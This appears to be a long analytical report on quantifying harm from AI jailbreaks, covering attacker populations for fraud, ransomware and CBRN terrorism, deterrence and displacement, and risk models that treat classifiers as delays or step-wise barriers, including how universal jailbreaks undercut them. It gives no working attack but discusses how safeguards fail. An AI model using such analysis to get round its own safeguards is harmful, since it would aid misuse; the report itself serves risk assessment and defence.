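Resilient Cyber, a newsletter for security professionals, points out that the draft does not consider where a company is using the model. A jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot is much less serious than the same jailbreak of an agent that controls live computer systems. CVSS has a similar weakness, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped basing repair deadlines on it. CISA's replacement considers whether attackers are exploiting a flaw. The newsletter would prefer a body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that sets software security standards, to maintain any jailbreak scale. The newsletter's author helped found OWASP's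 scoring system for AI flaws, which would be one alternative to Anthropic's.

On November 10, 2026, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had proposed a rating system in the style of CVSS. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of the four axes in Anthropic's earlier draft. A shared system would make ratings easier to compare between companies. But the Forum's members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so the companies whose models need rating would still write the criteria.

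## Estimating how many people would attempt harm

The first factor in the product for expected harm is the number of people who would use a jailbreak to hurt someone. Severity ratings, even correct ones, do not measure this number, and the evidence for estimating it is poor.

A provider could count the accounts that use a jailbreak, but the total would include people with very different aims. Some are curious whether it works. Some are researchers, like the 183 people who took part in Anthropic's test of its classifiers. Others want content that breaks a rule but hurts almost nobody, such as a crude joke or explicit fiction. Fraudsters, professional criminals, state hackers and people planning mass killings may use the same jailbreak.

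Dangerous users are hard to identify after the fact because they are so rare. Suppose a million people jailbreak a model in a year and 100 of them intend serious harm. A reviewer who spots all 100 but wrongly flags just 0.1% of the others would report about 1,100 dangerous users, eleven times the real number.

### From the curious to professional criminals

Most people who use jailbreaks may well be curious users, researchers or people after minor banned content, but there seems to be no reliable public count of them. A risk modeller can leave them out of an estimate of serious harm only by starting from evidence about attackers instead of jailbreaks.

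For fraud, that evidence suggests a very large number. UN News (2026) reports a UN human rights office estimate that at least 300,000 people work in online scam operations in South-East Asia. Many of them are trafficking victims, brought from 66 countries, so the number of people who decide to run a scam is much smaller. But the estimate excludes fraudsters in other regions.

Financial figures can't narrow the range much. The same UN report cites estimates that the industry takes in about $64 billion a year worldwide. But the UN drugs and crime office puts 2025 losses at between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion in East and South-East Asia, Australia and New Zealand alone, according to OCCRP's *UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected Criminal Economy*. In the United States, the FBI received about 453,000 complaints of cyber-enabled fraud in 2025, with losses above $17.7 billion,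 according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. These complaints don't show how many fraudsters there are, because one fraudster can have hundreds of victims and many victims never complain.

Ransomware gangs, which lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment, are easier to count because most of them advertise. The counts still differ by a factor of two:

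- Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* found more than 70 active sites on which gangs publish stolen data.
- Europol's *IOCTA 2026* (2026) lists more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025.
- Infosecurity Magazine's *A New Ransomware Threat Actor Emerges Every Week, Warns Report* (2026) cites a count of 146 groups in June 2026, up from 105 a year earlier. It includes any active group that has announced at least one victim.

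None of these is a count of people. Europol describes gangs that change their names and share members, so one person may appear under several brands. Some brands rent their software to almost anyone who signs up, and access to one well-known package costs about $500. Group-IB, a security company, reports that one gang offered each of the 300,000 members of a crime forum a personal access key. Most of them presumably never attacked anybody. The number of people ready to use ransomware is therefore somewhere between a few hundred and a few hundred thousand.

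Membership counts for groups that share jailbreaks or resell access to AI models would have the same weakness. A member may only read the posts, and one resold account may serve many customers.

By comparison, there are few states. Fewer than 200 exist and only some run serious hacking operations, but they do not publish the size of their teams. Murray and colleagues sort attackers by ability on a five-level scale, from amateur attempts to top-priority operations by the most capable states. They model phishing at the lowest level and espionage at the highest, with a separate number of actors for each scenario.

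### People who want mass casualties

For the rarest attackers, researchers usually start from a base rate, meaning how often such attacks have happened in the past. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026 Briefing* (2026) records 2,944 terrorist incidents and 5,582 deaths in 2025. Attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons made up 0.2% of terrorist attacks between 1970 and 2019, according to a medical review, *October 7th 2023 mass casualty incident in southern Israel*. At that share, about six of the 2025 incidents would be CBRN attacks.

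*Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological, & Nuclear Data Suite & Portal* (Binder, 2025) describes 593 events from a public University of Maryland database. In these events, which took place between 1990 and 2024, people acting outside any state's control pursued or used chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, mostly for ideological reasons. Of these, 284 got as far as an attack or an attempted one, and 28 of the attacks were biological, or 0.8 a year. Including plots that never became attacks raises the biological total to about 132, or 3.8 a year. Since 2011, every recorded biological attack has used a toxin, a poison made by a living thing, which cannot spread from person to person as a virus can.

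The attacks behind these averages came in large clusters. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo was responsible for the surge in the early 1990s, and al-Qa'ida in Iraq and Islamic State were responsible for two later ones. At least 43% of the attacks took place during an active insurgency, and all those recorded since 2021 were in Ukraine and Russia. Because the rate largely reflects armed groups using chemicals in war, it is a poor guide to how many lone novices would ask a chatbot for help with a virus.

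The long-run average also overstates recent activity. Binder reports that 2017 was the last year with more than ten events of any kind. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* describes a similar fall, from 32 chemical incidents in 2016 to between three and five a year by 2020–2021. However, lone attackers have carried out 93% of fatal terrorist attacks in the West since 2021, according to terrorism index findings quoted by Human Progress. Organized groups, which could pool skills, carried out most past CBRN events. If a model can give lone attackers some of the skills a group would have, they may be the relevant population, even though they hardly appear in the CBRN record so far.

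Counting rules also change the totals. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) used an earlier version of the Maryland database and found 980 deaths between 1990 and 2020. Binder's total is 546, although it covers four more years. Binder counts only people known to have died from the weapons themselves, whereas Tin and colleagues counted all recorded fatalities, which may include people killed by explosives in the same attack. The study of chemical terrorism found only 44 deaths over half a century. Tin and colleagues found 19 deaths in 123 events involving biological agents.

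A count limited to terrorists also misses people with other motives. The Maryland researchers keep a second database of 541 individuals that includes ordinary criminals. Twelve of the 541 carried out plots that killed at least five people each, and 203 in total. All twelve had criminal motives, and the researchers could confirm an advanced education for only one. Neither database can include people whom nobody caught or noticed. More than a third of the individuals operated in the United States, which Binder attributes mainly to the openness of American courts.

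A base rate is also a limited guide to what AI might change, because it counts only people who tried when trying was hard. Others may have wanted to cause harm too but never started because they saw no way to succeed, and no database of attacks can show how many there are.

### Asking experts

When records are insufficient, modellers ask specialists for estimates. Murray and colleagues had nine cybersecurity experts estimate how AI would change each factor for one type of attack, discuss their disagreements and then estimate again. The experts differed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the number of attempts each would make, than about the chance of success. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed one, while the number of attackers has no obvious upper limit. The experts also disagreed more when they considered more capable models.

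The researchers then had language models play experts. The models' probability estimates were close to the human ones, but they often predicted much smaller increases in the quantities. Agreement among the models would therefore be weak evidence that a figure is right. Experts on computer crime can at least start from data on past attacks, while for mass-casualty biology they would have to start from the handful of cases above.

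### Many weak attackers or a few strong ones

The number of attackers is of little use without some idea of their ability. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) uses a simple mathematical model to assess whether a biological catastrophe is more likely to come from one of many weak actors or one of a few powerful ones.

In one model, an attack is a chain of independent steps, all of which must succeed. An actor's chance of completing each step depends on their power, meaning their resources and skill. The chance follows an S-shaped curve, staying near zero for weak actors, rising steeply through a middle range and leveling off near certainty. Power follows a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones.

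They found that any attack would probably come from a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. An attacker has to succeed at every step, and small chances shrink very quickly when multiplied. In an invented example, 10,000 weak actors each have a 10% chance at each step, and ten strong actors each have a 90% chance.

| Steps required | Expected successes, 10,000 weak actors | Expected successes, 10 strong actors |
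|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 6.6 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 5.3 |

The ten strong actors are the greater danger when there are at least four steps; otherwise the weak ones are. Sandberg and Nelson likewise found that weaker actors can quickly overtake stronger ones as the number of steps falls.

A model that helps novices with a step can have nearly the same effect as removing that step. If help with one of the four steps raised the weak actors' chance of completing it from 10% to 90%, their expected successes would rise from 1 to 9, more than the strong actors' 6.6. On these assumptions, if novices could use a jailbreak to get that help, a government should worry more about the weak actors than the strong ones.

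The result changes if one step is much harder than the rest. Sandberg and Nelson found that the hardest step is then the main limit on what actors can do. Suppose the weak actors have only a one-in-10,000 chance of completing one of the four steps. Their expected successes fall to 0.001, and the same help with a different step raises that only to 0.009.

Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that anyone designing a new organism to cause a global catastrophe would have to find out empirically how it spreads in the outside world. Spread depends mostly on the environment and can't be worked out by calculation alone. Montague estimates that this step is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier ones, and concludes that only well-resourced actors could manage it, with or without AI. These multipliers are judgements, since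 Montague starts from the premise that empirical data are lacking. The argument also doesn't cover toxins or most known diseases. It supports assuming a small number of actors for the worst scenario and a larger number for lesser attacks.

### How much trouble people will take

Safeguards can reduce harm even when people can bypass them, because some people will give up. How many give up depends on what they expect to gain. The average loss in the FBI's fraud complaints was about $39,000, so a fraudster who expected even a fraction of that would hardly be put off by the cost of jailbreaking some leading models, which FAR.AI estimated at a few hundred dollars. Someone acting on impulse might stop at the first refusal.

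Attempted misuse can fall much more than harm does, because the people who give up first are probably also those least likely to have succeeded. Suppose that 90 casual attackers each have a 0.1% chance of success and ten committed ones each have a 5% chance. The expected number of successes is 0.59. A safeguard that deterred every casual attacker and none of the committed ones would cut attempts by 90% but expected successes by only about 15%.

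Direct evidence on deterrence is scarce, because a person who loses interest early leaves no record. Binder knows of 32 CBRN plots that the plotters abandoned, and thinks more could be learned about terrorists' abilities from such cases than from successful attacks. Twelve of the 32 plots led to a confirmed plan for a conventional attack. In Sydney in 2017, a cell working for Islamic State dropped its plan for a chemical attack, failed to get a bomb onto an aircraft, and then returned to chemicals before the authorities stopped it.

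### Where blocked users go

Displacement to other models means that a model's safeguards usually reduce total harm by less than they reduce its own misuse.

Suppose that 100 attackers each have a 5% chance of success with one AI model, 4% with a slightly weaker one and 1% without AI. The first model's developer then blocks all of them.

| What the 100 attackers do | Expected successes | Fall in total |
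|---|---|---|
| Use the original model (no safeguards) | 5.0 | – |
| All switch to an equally good model | 5.0 | 0% |
| 80 switch to the weaker model, 20 continue without AI | 3.4 | 32% |
| 50 switch to the weaker model, 50 continue without AI | 2.5 | 50% |
| All continue without AI | 1.0 | 80% |
| All give up | 0 | 100% |

In every row after the first, the developer could correctly report that misuse of its own model had fallen to zero.

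Open-weight models make displacement easier, and a developer cannot take one back once people have downloaded it. Each improvement in these models therefore permanently increases the help a blocked user can get.

Experience with ransomware suggests that determined criminals move elsewhere when they are disrupted. TechRadar's *Takedowns and arrests didn't slow down ransomware in 2025* reports that the total number of attacks grew even though police disrupted some of the largest gangs and others closed. The websites of one gang, Black Basta, went offline after its internal messages leaked, but Europol expects its members to carry on under another name.

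Other evidence suggests that moving sets criminals back. Europol reports that two linked gangs, Phobos and 8Base, declined after arrests. Police took down LockBit, once a leading gang, in 2024, and its attempts to return in 2025 had little success. By early 2026 it had recovered, and Check Point Research ranked it fourth in the world, with 163 victims in three months. The takedown therefore suppressed LockBit for more than a year, while rival gangs took up much of the business.

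Europol also cites industry reports that fraudsters often rely on public, jailbroken language models. This hints that protected models are better or more convenient for them than unprotected ones, since they would otherwise have little reason to use jailbreaks. But it is weak evidence, because "public" could include open-weight models.

The abandoned weapons plots can support either side. Twelve led to conventional plots, but the other 20 have no confirmed follow-up, and some of those plotters may have stopped. A bomb could kill fewer people than a successful biological attack and still be the greater danger, because it is much more likely to work. Binder notes that a government might therefore prefer not to push plotters away from an unpromising CBRN plan.

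All of this evidence is by analogy, since gangs and terrorist cells differ from individuals using a chatbot. Switching models takes far less effort than rebuilding a criminal business, which suggests there would be more displacement among AI users than among gangs, at least where another model offers similar help.

### Ten more attackers

In the four-factor product, doubling the number of attackers doubles the expected harm for any crime. But a given number of new attackers raises expected harm by a much larger proportion when there are few to begin with. If widely available jailbreaks led ten more people a year to attempt a biological attack, once each, and ten more to join the scam centres, the proportional increase would be much larger for biological attacks, because far fewer people already attempt them.

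| | Biological attacks | South-East Asian scams |
|---|---|---|
| Present level | 0.8 attacks a year | 300,000 workers |
| With ten more people | 10.8 attacks a year | 300,010 workers |
| Increase | 1,250% | 0.003% |

Expected harm from biological attacks would rise in proportion to the number of attempts only if the new attackers were as capable as past ones. Even so, nobody knows whether there would be zero, ten or a hundred extra attempts, and the estimate depends directly on that number. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) show this in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* with what they call a naive calculation. They assume one biological attack a year, extend the pattern of past death tolls to far larger attacks, and get about a 1.4 in a million chance of human extinction per year. With ten attacks a year, the same method would give 14 in a million. Correcting a jailbreak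 success rate of, say, 50% could not raise the estimate that much, because the rate can at most double.

For fraud, an error of 100,000 in the number of scam workers would change the estimate by a third. AI's effect on what each worker can do may matter more. Europol reports that fraud centres increasingly use voice chatbots to screen potential victims before a person takes over. If such tools made every worker 20% more productive, the effect would be the same as adding 60,000 workers.

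Displacement follows the same pattern. A fraudster can probably use a weaker model instead, and one fraudster more or fewer hardly changes the total. There is perhaps one serious biological attempt a year, so the effect of safeguards depends heavily on whether that person can find equally good help elsewhere. Safeguards could prevent most of the added risk if only well-protected models can provide that help, but they would prevent very little once an open-weight model can provide it too.

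## Combining the factors in a risk model

Three published risk models combine rough figures for the number of attackers, their persistence and the help they get from AI, each in a different way. Sharma and colleagues, in an appendix to their paper on classifiers, calculate how much safeguards lower an attacker's chance of finishing a long project. Clymer and colleagues treat safeguards as a delay that makes some people give up. Murray and colleagues estimate yearly losses from nine kinds of computer crime.

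| | Sharma and colleagues | Clymer and colleagues | Murray and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | Left out | Fixed number, estimated by experts | Attackers × attempts each |
| Chance of success | Product of identical steps | Rises with time spent | Product of different steps |
| Safeguards | Lower the chance at each step | Add time | Assumed to fail |
| Damage per success | Left out | Estimated by experts | Estimated in dollars |
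| World without the AI model | Left out | Included | Included |
| Result | Ratio of two success rates | Added harm per year | Harm per year, with and without AI |

Only Clymer and colleagues account for both safeguards and what would happen without the AI model, so only their method directly estimates how much harm a safeguarded model adds.

### A chain of steps

Sharma and colleagues imagine a scientific project in which a person must complete every one of *N* steps. At each step, the person has a 95% chance of success with an answer as detailed as a helpful-only model's, and a 50% chance with half the detail. Based on the results of their best tester, they assume that someone facing the safeguards gets full detail 60% of the time and half the detail otherwise. The average chance of completing a step is then

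*0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77*

and safeguards reduce the chance of finishing the project by a factor of (0.95 / 0.77)^*N*. For ten steps, that is about 8. For 50 steps it is about 36,000, because the chance of finishing falls from 7.7% to roughly two in a million.

In simulations by Sharma and colleagues, the chance of success over 50 steps fell by a median factor of about 100,000. This median need not match the ratio of two averages. In a typical run, 20 of the 50 steps would get half the detail, which makes success about 380,000 times less likely. A few runs have far fewer of these steps, which pulls the average reduction down to a factor of 36,000. The reported median lies between these two figures.

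The size of the reduction comes almost entirely from the assumption that the steps are independent. Under that assumption, an attacker who gets full detail at one step is no more likely to get it at the next, so an attacker has to be lucky at many steps to finish. Suppose instead that 60% of attackers have a jailbreak that gives full detail at every step, and 40% have one that never does. The first group finishes a 50-step project 7.7% of the time, as it would without safeguards, and the second group almost never finishes. The overall chance of finishing is then 60% of 7.7%, or 4.6%, which is less than a twofold reduction.

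The calculation also leaves out retries, although Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a real novice could probably recover from some errors by asking again. If a person notices each failure and can retry that step once, with a fresh draw for the level of detail, the 36,000-fold reduction shrinks to 13-fold, even though the steps are still independent.

| Assumption | Steps | Chance of finishing, no safeguards | Chance of finishing, safeguards | Reduction |
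|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate draw for each step | 10 | 59.9% | 7.3% | 8-fold |
| Separate draw for each step | 50 | 7.7% | 0.0002% | 36,000-fold |
| Separate draws, one retry per step | 10 | 97.5% | 58.1% | 1.7-fold |
| Separate draws, one retry per step | 50 | 88.2% | 6.6% | 13-fold |
| One draw for the whole project | 10 | 59.9% | 36.0% | 1.7-fold |
| One draw for the whole project | 50 | 7.7% | 4.6% | 1.7-fold |

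A universal jailbreak produces the pattern in the last two rows. Nobody found one in the contest that the 60% figure comes from, so treating the questions as a single draw is too pessimistic for that system. Treating them as fully separate draws is probably too optimistic, because one person tends to use the same techniques on every question.

With a single draw, safeguards reduce success by a factor of roughly one divided by the share of attackers who get full detail, however long the project is. If safeguards left only 1% of attackers with a universal jailbreak, the reduction would be about a hundredfold. A developer in that position would learn more from estimating this share than from averaging success over questions.

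Sharma and colleagues think their 60% figure greatly overestimates attackers' success. It comes from the best of more than a hundred participants, who received feedback on their answers and could exploit flaws in the marking. A lower figure would make the safeguards look better under any of the assumptions in the table. The researchers present the whole calculation as an illustration and note that the error bars on their graph don't account for the possibility that the risk model is wrong.

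The result is also a ratio, so estimating harm from it requires the number of attempts and the damage each success would do. It doesn't include what the same person could achieve with a search engine. If a search engine alone gave a 77% chance of success at each step, the safeguarded model would add nothing, and at 95%, even a model with no safeguards would add nothing.

### Safeguards as a delay

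Clymer and colleagues propose a method in which testers work through a set of harmful requests that experts have written to represent a particular crime. The developer records how many requests each tester has completed over time. An answer can earn partial credit, based on how it compares with what the assistant would say without safeguards.

The developer does not ban testers' accounts during this exercise, because bans would interrupt the search for jailbreaks. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account, and the developer adds that time whenever it would have banned a tester. The combined results form a safeguard-evasion curve, which shows how much extra time a person needs to get a given number of requests answered.

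Two more inputs come mainly from experts. A time-cost curve gives the chance that an attempt succeeds after a certain amount of time. It starts near zero and rises, and it rises faster with an AI assistant's help. A willingness-to-pay distribution describes how long people persist before they stop, with time as the price they pay. The annual risk is then

*R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage per success, *p(t)* is the chance of success after time *t*, and *f(t)* describes how many people persist for that long. The integral averages the chance of success over everyone who tries. The assistant's uplift is *R* with the safeguarded assistant minus *R* with no assistant.

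The curve for the safeguarded assistant comes from shifting the unguarded one to the right:

*p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)*

In this equation, *r* is the number of requests a person has had answered, *Q* is the number they would make per day without obstruction, and *E(r)* is the extra time spent evading safeguards. If ten weeks with an unguarded assistant would give someone a 2% chance of success, and evading the safeguards takes another ten weeks, they reach the same 2% after 20 weeks.

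The printed formula for the risk with no assistant mistakenly uses the success curve for the unguarded assistant. Under the definitions just above it, the formula should use the curve with no assistant. The printed version would always give an uplift of zero or less, because safeguards never speed people up.

Suppose, for example, that 100 people a year attempt a crime and that safeguards double the time everything takes. Someone who persists for 12 weeks then gets only as far as they would have in six weeks using an assistant without safeguards.

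| How long people persist | Attempts per year | Success with no assistant | Success with unguarded assistant | Success with safeguarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 60 | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 12 weeks | 30 | 0.1% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 30 weeks | 10 | 1% | 10% | 3% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.13 | 1.66 | 0.45 |

The unguarded assistant adds 1.53 successes a year and the safeguarded one adds 0.32, so the safeguards prevent about four fifths of the added harm. Most of the remaining harm comes from the ten most persistent people.

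How the delay is distributed over time matters as much as its average length. Suppose that a person instead spends two weeks finding a universal jailbreak and has no trouble after that. Someone who persists for 30 weeks would have 28 weeks of unobstructed help, and the assistant would add about 1.2 successes a year. The safeguards would then prevent only a fifth of the added harm. This is the single-draw problem again, because obstacles do not accumulate when one jailbreak works for every later step.

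Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions. They acknowledge that some are false, but argue that a developer can choose the inputs so that any error overstates the risk:

- A novice can cause large-scale harm in this way only by spending at least two weeks on it.
- The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year.
- Each attempt is independent of the others.
- The assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
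- People make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, but take longer.
- People make a fixed number of requests per day and would gain little from making more.

Assuming that people keep making the same requests ignores the possibility that they look for help elsewhere. In the example, if safeguards made everything take five times as long, an attacker with 30 weeks would get the equivalent of six weeks of help and a 0.5% chance of success, which is lower than the 1% chance without any assistant. A real attacker might notice the lack of progress and go back to textbooks or switch to another company's model. A cautious modeller would therefore never let the safeguarded curve fall below the curve for the best alternative.

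### Three months' warning

The method can also estimate how quickly a developer must react when safeguards fail. Clymer and colleagues simulated a deployment in which people begin attempts at random times and a universal jailbreak suddenly appears. They assumed that the number of attempts stays constant, that the jailbreak makes the assistant as useful as one without safeguards, and that a person partway through an attempt continues from the same level of progress, but faster.

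In the example, the annualized risk stayed level until the jailbreak appeared, then rose and settled at a higher level. It took three months to cross the threshold for acceptable risk, because attempts take a long time and most people who benefit from the jailbreak still have weeks or months of work ahead. A developer who promised to fix the problem or restrict access within a month would therefore have acted in time.

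The three-month figure depends on the example's inputs and is not a forecast. If the jailbreak also attracted new attackers, the risk would probably cross the threshold sooner. Clymer and colleagues leave fast crimes as an open problem, because a developer could not respond quickly enough. Responding within a month may be adequate for a crime that takes a novice half a year but useless against an AI agent that can break into a company network in hours, even if the same jailbreak enables both.

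They call their uplift calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also warn against choosing a cautious value for every input, because the combined estimate could cause so many false alarms that it burdens developers for no benefit.

### Nine kinds of computer crime

Murray and colleagues published their models in December 2025. Most of the lead authors work at SaferAI, a risk-management group. The team first estimated the four factors for each kind of crime, assuming attackers get no real benefit from AI. They used police and industry data, and an outside specialist reviewed each estimate. They took the steps of each attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 objectives that attackers pursue, such as getting into a network or stealing data.

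The researchers then needed to know how much AI changes each factor. No experiment measures this directly, so they used two sets of test problems to gauge AI models' ability. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws that companies had paid people to report. The researchers described a problem to an expert and asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve it.

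The researchers approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. These nine covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, which required 50 sets of estimates from each specialist. Each set included a best guess, a plausible range and a level of confidence. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts, and one human specialist checked the answers for implausible values.

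They combined the estimates by Monte Carlo sampling, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each time, the computer picked one expert, drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and multiplied the values. Drawing all the values from one expert keeps related opinions together, such as those of a pessimist who expects both more attackers and larger losses. The output is a distribution of possible annual losses.

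For ransomware against smaller companies, the distribution of the human experts' estimates was so skewed that its average was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated values. The expected harm therefore depends largely on a few very high estimates. Some individual answers were also odd. One expert gave the same estimates for every level of AI ability, and another gave a figure a third as large as the baseline.

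### What the scenarios show

With the AI available in October 2025, estimated harm was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The attacker levels below run from amateurs (1) to the most capable states (5).

| Scenario | Attacker level | Expected annual harm with AI | Chance that an attack succeeds with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice fraud by phishing | 1 | Higher (largest proportional rise) | Higher |
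| Data theft with bought passwords | 2 | Higher | No improvement |
| Stealing and selling network access | 2 | Higher | Higher |
| Flooding a service with traffic | 3 | Higher | Higher |
| Ransomware, smaller companies | 3 | Higher | Higher |
| Ransomware, large companies | 3 | Lower | Higher |
| Sabotage of smaller infrastructure | 4 | Higher | Higher |
| Sabotage of large infrastructure | 4 | Higher | Higher |
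| Espionage against defence companies | 5 | Lower | No improvement |

For data theft, the rise came partly from a large increase in the number of attacks, even though individual attacks did not improve. To work out how much each factor contributed, Murray and colleagues compared the logarithms of the changes, because logarithms turn a product into a sum. If AI doubled the number of attackers and quadrupled the chance of success, harm would rise eightfold, and they would attribute a third of the rise to the number of attackers and two thirds to the success rate. The main cause varied between scenarios, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. The simulated experts thought that more frequent attacks would increase the risk of arrest and require infrastructure that attackers lack.

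The two declines are weak evidence that AI reduces those crimes. The simulated experts did suggest that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or get in their way. But they also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which can lower an average even when the best guess rises. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the researchers used a distribution with this average:

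*average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6*

Suppose that the baseline estimate is most likely 2, with a range from 1 to 20 and an average of 4.8. If a simulated expert raises the most likely value to 2.5 but narrows the range to between 1 and 4, the average falls by almost half, to 2.5, even though the estimate of harm in the typical case has risen.

The simulated experts may also have understated the other increases. On ransomware, their probabilities stayed within 15% of the human experts' figures, but their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. Such errors multiply, so if the estimates for the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per success were each 70% too low, their product would be less than 3% of the correct figure. In some cases, the human experts' estimate of the total increase was more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

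The estimate for phishing, which shows the largest proportional rise, has a further weakness because neither set of test problems measures the ability to deceive people. The simulated experts had to infer that ability from skill at finding flaws in software. Experiments that count clicks on phishing emails would give more direct evidence for that part of the estimate.

### How far the inputs have aged

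The "current AI" in these results could solve 55% of the Cybench problems and 12.5% of the BountyBench problems. Since then, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have taken control of AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. The test conditions favoured the attacker, but the result still shows that the 2025 setting is a poor description of today's strongest models.

Murray and colleagues also estimated harm for a hypothetical AI that could solve every problem in both sets, and found a total that was again significantly higher. This setting may now be the better guide. In the scenario on sabotage of large infrastructure, for example, the simulated experts thought 2025 models could not meaningfully help with sophisticated attacks, but that an AI that could solve every problem would probably succeed at them against real targets too.

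The hypothetical setting also caps the method's estimates, so two AI models that solve every problem would get the same estimate even if one were far more capable. Keeping the method up to date therefore requires harder tests and new expert estimates. The method would also need to account for defenders, who may use AI to improve their defenses. The researchers left this out because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster.

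The study also leaves out safeguards, because it assumes that attackers have full access to a model's abilities. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying by the probability that an attacker gets that access. Only the harm that AI adds should be multiplied by this probability. If AI raised losses from $10 million to $15 million a year and half of attackers could get past the safeguards, the estimate would be about $12.5 million. Multiplying the whole $15 million by a half would give $7.5 million, as if the safeguards also prevented crimes that do not involve AI.

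### From one scenario to a legal threshold

The nine scenarios each describe a narrow kind of attack, so adding them up does not give the effect of AI on all computer crime. Anterola and colleagues build on the same method but start from its total worldwide cost. They cite an early 2026 estimate of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate combines surveys of victims with spending on security, and leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations.

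The choice of total for existing harm can determine whether a new AI model's estimated harm passes a legal threshold. In 2024, people reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI, which Anterola and colleagues treat as a lower bound. If a new model raised harm from computer crime by 1%, it would add $166 million a year to the FBI's total, or $5 billion to the worldwide estimate, with a range from $1 billion to $10 billion. Only the $5 billion figure passes the $1 billion mark in California's law on advanced AI. The comparison is loose because the law concerns damage from a single incident, while the estimate covers a whole year.

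Anterola and colleagues also add a multiplier for how a company releases a model, which is 1 for a model that anyone can use through the company's servers. The multiplier is lower when the company restricts access to trusted customers, and it can exceed 1 for an open-weight model, because users can remove its safeguards and build it into automated tools. A jailbreak would affect the estimate through this multiplier, which the researchers regard as the part of their calculation with the weakest evidence.

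Risk modellers distinguish between steps an attacker must complete and alternative ways of completing one. An attacker who could enter a network either by phishing, with a 30% chance, or through a software flaw, with a 20% chance, has a 44% chance of getting in if the two are independent. Safeguards that cut the phishing chance to 10% would lower the total only to 28%. If the attacker had to do both, the same safeguards would cut the chance of success by two thirds, from 6% to 2%. A modeller who treats alternatives as essential steps will therefore overestimate the value of safeguards that block only one of them.

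The numbers they use in this structure are their own illustrative judgements, which they would like to replace with structured expert estimates, incident records and audited tests of safeguards. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) includes a similar calculation, which turns a benchmark result into an expected annual liability, but warns that this demonstrates a method and is not a general way to convert test scores into harm.

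### Forecasts of biological attacks

Anterola and colleagues applied their method to biological weapons and concluded that the evidence was too limited to support a numerical estimate. One alternative is to ask people directly for the probability of the final outcome, without estimating the separate factors.

In a 2025 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. That figure fell to 0.4% with both stronger protection against jailbreaks on privately held models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

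Taken at face value, these medians imply that AI adds 1.2 percentage points of risk a year without the two protections and 0.1 points with them. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, the question's minimum, that is 1,200 expected deaths a year without the protections and 100 with them. The difference can't all be attributed to jailbreak resistance, because the lower figure also assumes DNA screening. These estimates are also approximate, because the difference between two medians may not equal the change a typical expert expects.

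Most of the experts thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but follow-up testing suggested that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. The experts' estimate for a world with such AI may therefore be more relevant, though their mistake about timing is a reason to be cautious about their other judgements. No past attack has come close to the death toll in the question, so nobody can check even the 0.3% against a record of similar events.

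### A verdict in words

AI companies often judge risk without giving a number. In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic judged its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons to be "very low but not negligible". It gave the same verdict on the risk its models add to what other companies' models already create, and on the total risk if every developer had similar models and practices. Assessing both keeps each company from comparing itself only with its rivals and concluding that it adds no risk.

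Anthropic's argument resembles the one Clymer and colleagues make, but it doesn't use curves. Anthropic expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a biological weapon. It is therefore most concerned about universal jailbreaks that preserve the quality of answers and can be found by anyone with an internet search. In 2025 it predicted that such jailbreaks would be available on at most 10 to 20% of days. As of February 2026, it knew of none that had become public since it introduced its upgraded classifiers in May 2025.

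If a jailbreak were available only one day in every five to ten, and an attacker could work only on those days, the project would take five to ten times as long. But if the attacker could ask every question on one of those days and save the answers, the delay would be a few days at most. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't confidently rule out an attacker getting a useful plan from a single session. It considers sustained help much more valuable to someone with months to spend, and says it would be less confident in the safeguards if that were wrong.

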